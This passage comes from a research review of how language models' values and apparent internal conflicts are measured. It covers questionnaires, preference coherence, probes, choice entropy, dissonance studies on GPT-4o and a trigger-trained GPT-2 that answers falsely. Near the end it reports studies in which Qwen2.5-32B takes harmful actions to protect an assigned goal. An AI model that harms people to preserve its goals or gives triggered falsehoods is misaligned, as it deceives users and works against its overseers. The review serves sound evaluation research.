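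Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Associations went in the predicted direction 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

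Han and colleagues also told models to adopt a personality. Telling them to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores on the questionnaire but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (p = .67). They conclude that such instructions mainly change how models describe themselves.

This test is indirect because it relies on a comparison with people. Agreeable people may yield to others more often, but a model could be agreeable in tone and still keep its answer without contradicting its questionnaire responses. The analysis also looked for associations within each model, across different prompts, temperatures and repetitions. If a model gives nearly the same questionnaire answers every time, there is little variation to correlate with its behaviour. Han and colleagues found that alignment training made most trait scores more stable, which would make any real association harder to detect.

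A more direct test would ask a model whether it would change its answer if a user disagreed, and then have a user disagree. Plunkett and colleagues' models did better when self-reports and behavior were matched this closely, by comparing the weight the models said they gave each factor with the weight it had in their choices. Questionnaires about broad traits may be a particularly poor way to predict what a model does.

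### No values, several characters or a bad test

Incoherent choices could mean that a model has no stable values. They could also come from a mixture of characters that are each coherent. Ajayi and colleagues cite the proposal that a model can play many personas and has no single stable identity. Suppose a model plays one of three characters at random in each conversation:

| Character | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
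|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Each character's preferences are transitive, but the choices pooled across many conversations form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two thirds of the time.

An evaluator could test for such a mixture of characters by asking for all three comparisons in one conversation. The cycles should mostly disappear if each conversation brings out a single character, but remain about as common if the model has no stable values. However, the model can see its earlier answers and may keep its later answers consistent with them. The evaluator could also name a character in the prompt and check whether coherence improves.

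Different prompts can produce different preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at .13. A fitted utility function may therefore describe a character in a particular setting better than it describes the model. But prompts do not always produce the intended character. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from 15 countries, and the models' answers differed from the human answers more than human answers differed between countries. If naming a character fails to improve coherence, the prompt may have failed to establish the character.

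The test itself could also cause the failures. Two steps on a ladder may differ too little, or a change may improve one aspect and worsen another. In that case, failures should cluster on the same ladders for every model, people should make the same reversals, and rewriting those ladders should remove most of the failures. The high accuracy in direct comparisons counts against this explanation. However, Ajayi and colleagues accept that some steps may be too similar and suggest comparing models' judgements with people's.

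They also argue that random noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas models with reasoning passed 89% of the curves about life and species but only 43% of those about religion. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. This evidence is weak because only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only four concerned life and species.

Left-out choices can be predicted accurately, which does not fit the strongest version of the "no values" explanation, that choices are arbitrary. A weaker version is still plausible, in which a model has stable preferences on some subjects and improvises on others. If that is right, its choices would remain incoherent on the same subjects even after an evaluator fixed both the character and the ladders.

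### A utility function the model may not compute

Even perfectly coherent choices would not show that a model assigns utilities and compares them. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the point that fitting a utility function to a set of choices is easy. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically has complete and transitive preferences. A utility function fits them perfectly, although the program only compares letters. A table that lists a choice for each pair of outcomes could also produce coherent preferences. Block's conversation machine was too large to build, but a table for 500 outcomes would need only 124,750 entries.

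Tests on new outcomes can rule out some of these alternatives. The ladders would expose the alphabetical program, because a better kayak does not come earlier in the alphabet. Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles. If a model maximises expected utility, its utility for a gamble L should equal the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σᵢ pᵢ U(oᵢ)

Larger models came closer to this, even when the prompt did not state the probabilities. This result is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original outcomes alone, because such a fit does not guarantee it. But a model could do well on both the ladders and the gambles by predicting how much people would like each outcome. It would then be computing something like a utility, though that number might not affect what it does elsewhere.

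Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict the fitted utilities from hidden states, more accurately in larger models. Probing can show that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it to choose. The researchers also found that different models' utilities become more alike with scale, so much of the information the probes detect may be common knowledge about which outcomes people consider good. Shifting the hidden states along a probe's direction would better test whether the model uses the information, and the evidence would be stronger if both forced choices and free-text answers changed.

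Their retraining experiment comes closer to such a test. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on unseen comparisons from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model's answers to open questions named the option with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. This is consistent with free answers and forced choices having a common source that the training changed. However, many of the free answers could also have matched the new utilities without changing, because the model already agreed with the assembly on nearly three quarters of the comparisons before the training.

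## Signs of internal conflict in text

People often say that a model is torn when its choices are inconsistent. Strictly, this means that the model has an internal conflict, with incompatible internal states active at the same time. An observer who has only the text has to infer such a conflict from signs such as hedging or a change of mind.

### Conflict in the prompt

Conflict between instructions is much easier to establish than conflict within the model, because the instructions are in the prompt. If a company's instructions limit a chatbot to one sentence and a user asks it for an essay, no reply can satisfy both. This doesn't show that the model has an internal conflict. It may have learned to put the company's instructions first, and applying that rule may take no more deliberation than answering an ordinary question.

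A contradictory prompt does not necessarily make a model's behaviour unstable. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes experiments in which the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gave a model a self-contradictory identity. Models could stably prefer this identity even when they were able to switch to a coherent one. Earlier models often failed to notice the contradiction, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

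A prompt that contains no contradiction could also cause internal conflict. For example, the statement that George Auriol worked in London conflicts only with what a model learned in training, and the text doesn't show how strongly the model holds the learned answer.

### Four signs and their ordinary explanations

*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), which applies methods from psychology to language models, lists hedging, over-justification and sudden shifts in position as dissonance-like behaviours. Different answers to the same prompt across repeated samples and unusually long reasoning may also be signs of internal conflict.

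| Sign | How conflict could produce it | How it could arise without conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Two answers both have strong support | Training rewarded cautious phrases on sensitive subjects |
| Reversal within a reply | A second tendency overtakes the first | The reply begins with a stock refusal, or the model corrects a mistake |
| Split choices | Two strong tendencies balance | The model has no basis for either answer |
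| Longer reasoning | The model keeps returning to the option it rejected | The problem has more steps, or training rewarded long traces |

An evaluator can test some of these explanations with matched questions. If a model hedges on whether euthanasia is right, the evaluator could also ask in which countries it is legal. Equal hedging on both questions would suggest that the subject itself triggers the hedging. If a model reasons at length about a problem, the evaluator could compare a problem with as many facts to consider, where all of them support the same answer.

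### What a split choice measures

Split choices are the easiest of these signs to quantify. The usual measure is choice entropy, the same quantity that Ackerman calculated from token probabilities, but taken over the share of samples that pick each option. With logarithms to base 2, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit. For a 90/10 split,

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Choice entropy measures how evenly a model's answers divide, whatever the reason. With two options, the split depends only on the margin between their scores, so two large opposed influences can give the same result as two small ones. Suppose a model has to decide whether to tell a friend a painful truth. Honesty adds 4 to the margin and kindness subtracts 4, which leaves a margin of 0, a 50/50 split and an entropy of 1 bit. In a second model, the two considerations add and subtract only 0.2. This model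 is close to indifferent, but its split and entropy are the same.

Removing one consideration would distinguish the two models. If the evaluator rewrites the story so that the truth hurts nobody, the first model's margin rises to 4 and the second's to 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the first then tells the truth 98% of the time and the second 55%. This test needs only text, but it shows that each consideration can change the answer, not that both are active at once. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it might consider only one of them in each sample, and the samples could then split evenly without a conflict in any of them.

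Entropy also depends on the sampling settings. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 turns a 90/10 split into about 86/14 and raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.58 bits. Small samples add noise. If the true split is 90/10, ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero.

### Two probes that disagree

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal counterpart to split choices. They used short moral scenarios from a benchmark whose parts correspond to different ethical theories. One probe learned to classify scenarios about duties (deontology) from a model's hidden states, and another did the same for scenarios about consequences (utilitarianism). They then applied both probes to the same scenario and calculated a conflict score:

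C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Here p_d and p_u are the two probes' predicted probabilities, and c is a probe's confidence. If the probes give .9 and .1, both confidences are .8 and the score C is .64. If they give .9 and .5, the second probe's confidence is 0, so C is 0. The score is high only when the probes disagree and both have high confidence.

The researchers took scenarios with conflict scores in the top and bottom quarters, sampled ten responses to each at a temperature of 1.2, and measured choice entropy. In Mistral-7B, the correlation between conflict and entropy was .362 (95% confidence interval .12 to .56), which accounts for about 13% of the variation in entropy. The correlation was .290 in Qwen-2.5-7B and .317 in Llama-3.3-70B. These figures may overstate the relation across all scenarios, because leaving out the middle half tends to raise a correlation.

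Xu and colleagues caution that difficult scenarios may raise both the conflict score and entropy. If difficulty correlated .60 with each, and nothing else connected the two, they would correlate at .60 × .60 = .36, enough to produce the whole result in Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they name this as a priority for later work.

Xu and colleagues' follow-up checks also cast doubt on the probes. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions agreed poorly with their earlier ones, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. Pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction changed whether the model preferred option A or B but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. The probes also stayed confident when applied to the wrong kind of scenario, so a high conflict score may mean only that one probe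 was confidently wrong about unfamiliar material. The study found a modest association between disagreeing probes and variable choices, which is weak evidence that the model was weighing two ethical theories against each other.

An indicator based on token probabilities that predicts whether one model will be persuaded may need validating again in another. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) challenged four models on 12 health-science claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. It tested two indicators of internal uncertainty in two open models and found that their relation to persuasion differed between the models.

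### The same wrong answer from different states

A more direct approach is to train two models to give the same answers, where only one has learned something that conflicts with them. Nyoma (2026) did this in *Rift* with GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (117 and 345 million parameters). One copy learned to answer simple factual questions correctly unless they contained a trigger word, in which case it learned to answer wrongly. Another copy learned only the wrong answers. With the trigger present, both gave the same wrong answers, but only the first had also learned the correct ones.

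Nyoma put the hidden states for all tokens of a prompt into a matrix and calculated its "residual rank":

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / Σᵢ σᵢ

The singular values σᵢ, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a series of directions. A high residual rank means that eight of these directions leave out much of the matrix. In GPT-2 small, residual rank averaged .165 for the model answering against its training and .077 for the model that had learned only wrong answers. In GPT-2 medium, the averages were .178 and .078. When the first model answered truthfully, its values were .076 in GPT-2 small and .082 in GPT-2 medium, close to those of the second model.

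Nyoma calls this a conflict signature, but the comparison is flawed because only the prompts in the conflict condition contained the trigger word, and the GPT-2 experiments did not control for length. A matrix for a prompt of n tokens has at most n nonzero singular values, so a 12-token prompt leaves at most four outside the top eight, and two extra tokens would raise that limit to six. Nyoma also describes the second model as having no internal truth, but it too started from GPT-2, which could have learned some of the facts in its original training.

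Nyoma found similar differences in three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When these models gave false answers in a role-play, their residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as when they answered honestly. For the smallest model, he also lengthened the honest prompts to match the role-play prompts. The ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33, though the false answer still had the higher rank for all 20 facts. The padding was one word repeated, which probably adds less variety to the hidden states than a role-play instruction of the same length. Nyoma also told the model in that instruction that the true answer was wrong in the story, so part of the conflict was already in the prompt. In a bluffing game, the model had to invent its own false answer, which avoids this objection, and false answers had a higher rank there too.

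None of this shows that the measured pattern causes the answer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Nyoma averaged the difference between the hidden states for false and honest answers and added it while the model was answering honestly. This produced incoherent text instead of plausible falsehoods. Subtracting the difference during false answers did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

The GPT-2 result is still useful as a constructed example of identical answers with measurably different internal states, and a small model is enough to provide one. But the experiment can't show how often this happens in models that weren't trained to switch when they see a trigger, or whether residual rank would detect it there. Nyoma tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and the commercial models that people most often describe as torn have had far more training in how to respond to conflicting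 demands.

### Essays about Putin

The best-known claim of humanlike conflict in a language model concerns cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Leon Festinger described this in the 1950s as the strain of holding conflicting thoughts. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view, and their attitude then often shifts towards the position they argued for. The theory predicts a larger shift when they believe they chose to write the essay.

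Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this experiment for GPT-4o. In their first study, they told the model that it could freely choose to write a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin, but that one of the two would be more useful to them. They collected 50 positive essays, 50 negative essays and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated, asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, and had it rate him on four seven-point scales.

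The ratings moved strongly towards the essay's position. The averages of the positive and negative groups were 3.8 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions, and half of the prompts demanded a particular essay instead of offering a choice. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| | Essay demanded | Choice offered |
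|---|---|---|
| After a positive essay | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| After a control essay | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| After a negative essay | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.759 | 2.322 |
| Cohen's d for that gap | 3.229 | 4.179 |

Offering the model a choice made the gap 32% larger, and the increase in the shift was statistically significant in both directions. About three quarters of that larger gap appeared without the choice. To check whether the model had simply written better essays when given a choice, the researchers used Claude 3.5 to rate the essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the result.

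According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on the original scale after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. These shifts are large. Lehr and colleagues compare the d values with those from human studies, but this comparison is difficult because Cohen's d divides the shift by the spread of the ratings. In a human study that spread includes differences between people, whereas here it reflects only how much one model varies between conversations.

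Lehr and colleagues claim that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self, reasoning that an effect of choice implies something that chooses. They do not claim that it feels dissonance or is conscious. They think the most likely explanation is emergent mimicry of human behaviour, but say they cannot tell how closely GPT-4o's mechanism resembles the human one.

The simplest explanation for most of the shift is that the essay was still in the context. A model predicts text that fits what came before, so praise makes further praise more likely. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that putting a single false statement before factual questions cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.4% to 22.4%, and that models became less accurate even when the added text was their own earlier answer. Lehr and colleagues accept that the context probably contributed,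 since essays the model was required to write also shifted the ratings, but they argue that it does not predict the extra effect of choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and varied who wrote the essay. The ratings moved towards the essay whether the model had written it or the user had supplied it, so the basic shift can occur without the model having acted against any attitude of its own. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study's comparison between offering a choice and demanding an essay, so their data don't explain why offering a choice enlarged the shift. They point out that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's output, and offering a choice also changes the wording. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins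 et al*, deny that they had treated the model as human and present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

Free choice is also a less reliable sign of dissonance in people than textbooks suggest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports an experiment with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees came to view them more favourably, but those given a choice shifted no more than those given none. GPT-4o behaved more like the people described in textbooks than those in this replication. It could have learned the pattern from those textbooks, which would fit the mimicry explanation.

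Even a reliable effect of choice would not establish conflict. Lehr and colleagues mention self-perception theory, which explains the same shifts without discomfort by proposing that people infer their attitudes from what they have done. A model could likewise treat a freely chosen essay as better evidence of the writer's opinion than an assigned one. To test this, researchers could supply the essay and tell the model that another writer had either chosen the topic freely or been ordered to write on it. If the freely chosen essay still moved the ratings more, the effect would not depend on the model representing itself as the one who chose.

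### One conflict in several formats

In the Putin experiment, the essay and the offer of a choice changed the ratings. The answer format can matter as much, even when the conflict stays the same. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal it could preserve only by doing harm, and presented the same 94 conflicts in several formats. The table shows the average probability of choosing harm for the one-token format, and it shows the share of responses that took the harmful action for the others.

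| How the model met the conflict | Harmful |
|---|---|
| All facts in one prompt, answer with one token | 37.5% |
| All facts in one prompt, describe the next action | 47.8% |
| All facts in one prompt, call a software tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, messages open and harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, messages open but no hint about what to do | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, model must find the messages | 2.8% |

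A low rate can mean that the model refused or that it never reached a decision. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two:

harmful rate = share that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

For the written description this is .917 × .521, and for the tool call it is .869 × .849. The tool call therefore made the model's decisions more harmful, not more frequent. In the last mailbox setting, 84% of the runs reached no decision. Of the 16% that did, a little over one in six ended in harm, and the model refused in only about 13% of all runs. Someone who saw only the 2.8% might credit the model with firm restraint, and someone who saw the unfinished runs might conclude that it was paralysed by conflict. It may just have failed to find the relevant messages. (The sorting of runs is itself imperfect, since an author who checked 30 of them agreed with the automatic judge on 25.)

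Choice entropy can change just as sharply. When the researchers moved from a bare statement of the conflict to a fictional scenario, both answered with one token, the margin in favour of harm followed the line

scenario margin = −7.53 + 1.10 × bare margin

A bare margin of 6.85 means the model chooses harm 99.9% of the time, with an entropy close to zero. On this line, the same conflict has a scenario margin of about zero, or a 50/50 split with an entropy of 1 bit. An evaluator would therefore call the model decided if they used only the bare statement, but might call it torn if they used only the scenario. The order of the conflicts was more stable across the two formats than the rates were, with a rank correlation of .69.

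Part of the study resembles the test of changing one consideration at a time. Jaipersaud and Creager had the model compare 14 goals with each other and 18 harms with each other, which gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. The goal's weighted score minus the harm's explained 56% of the variation in the one-token margins for conflicts left out of the fit. The goal and the harm therefore influence the answer in opposite directions, as expected if the model weighs them. The same result would also occur if the model formed a single overall judgement of each case, without two competing states.

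In a further experiment, the model gave a one-token choice and then called a tool, and the call almost always matched the choice. This agreement doesn't show that a single-token choice predicts what the model would do if it had not answered first. The researchers had often inserted the choice themselves, and the model followed it whether or not it would have made that choice. It acted harmfully about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful choice and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. GPT-4o's ratings followed user-supplied essays in much the same way.

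All these figures come from one model, and other models may react differently to the same changes of format. An evaluator who claims that a model puts its goal above avoiding harm would need to show that preference in several formats and report how often the model reached a decision in each.
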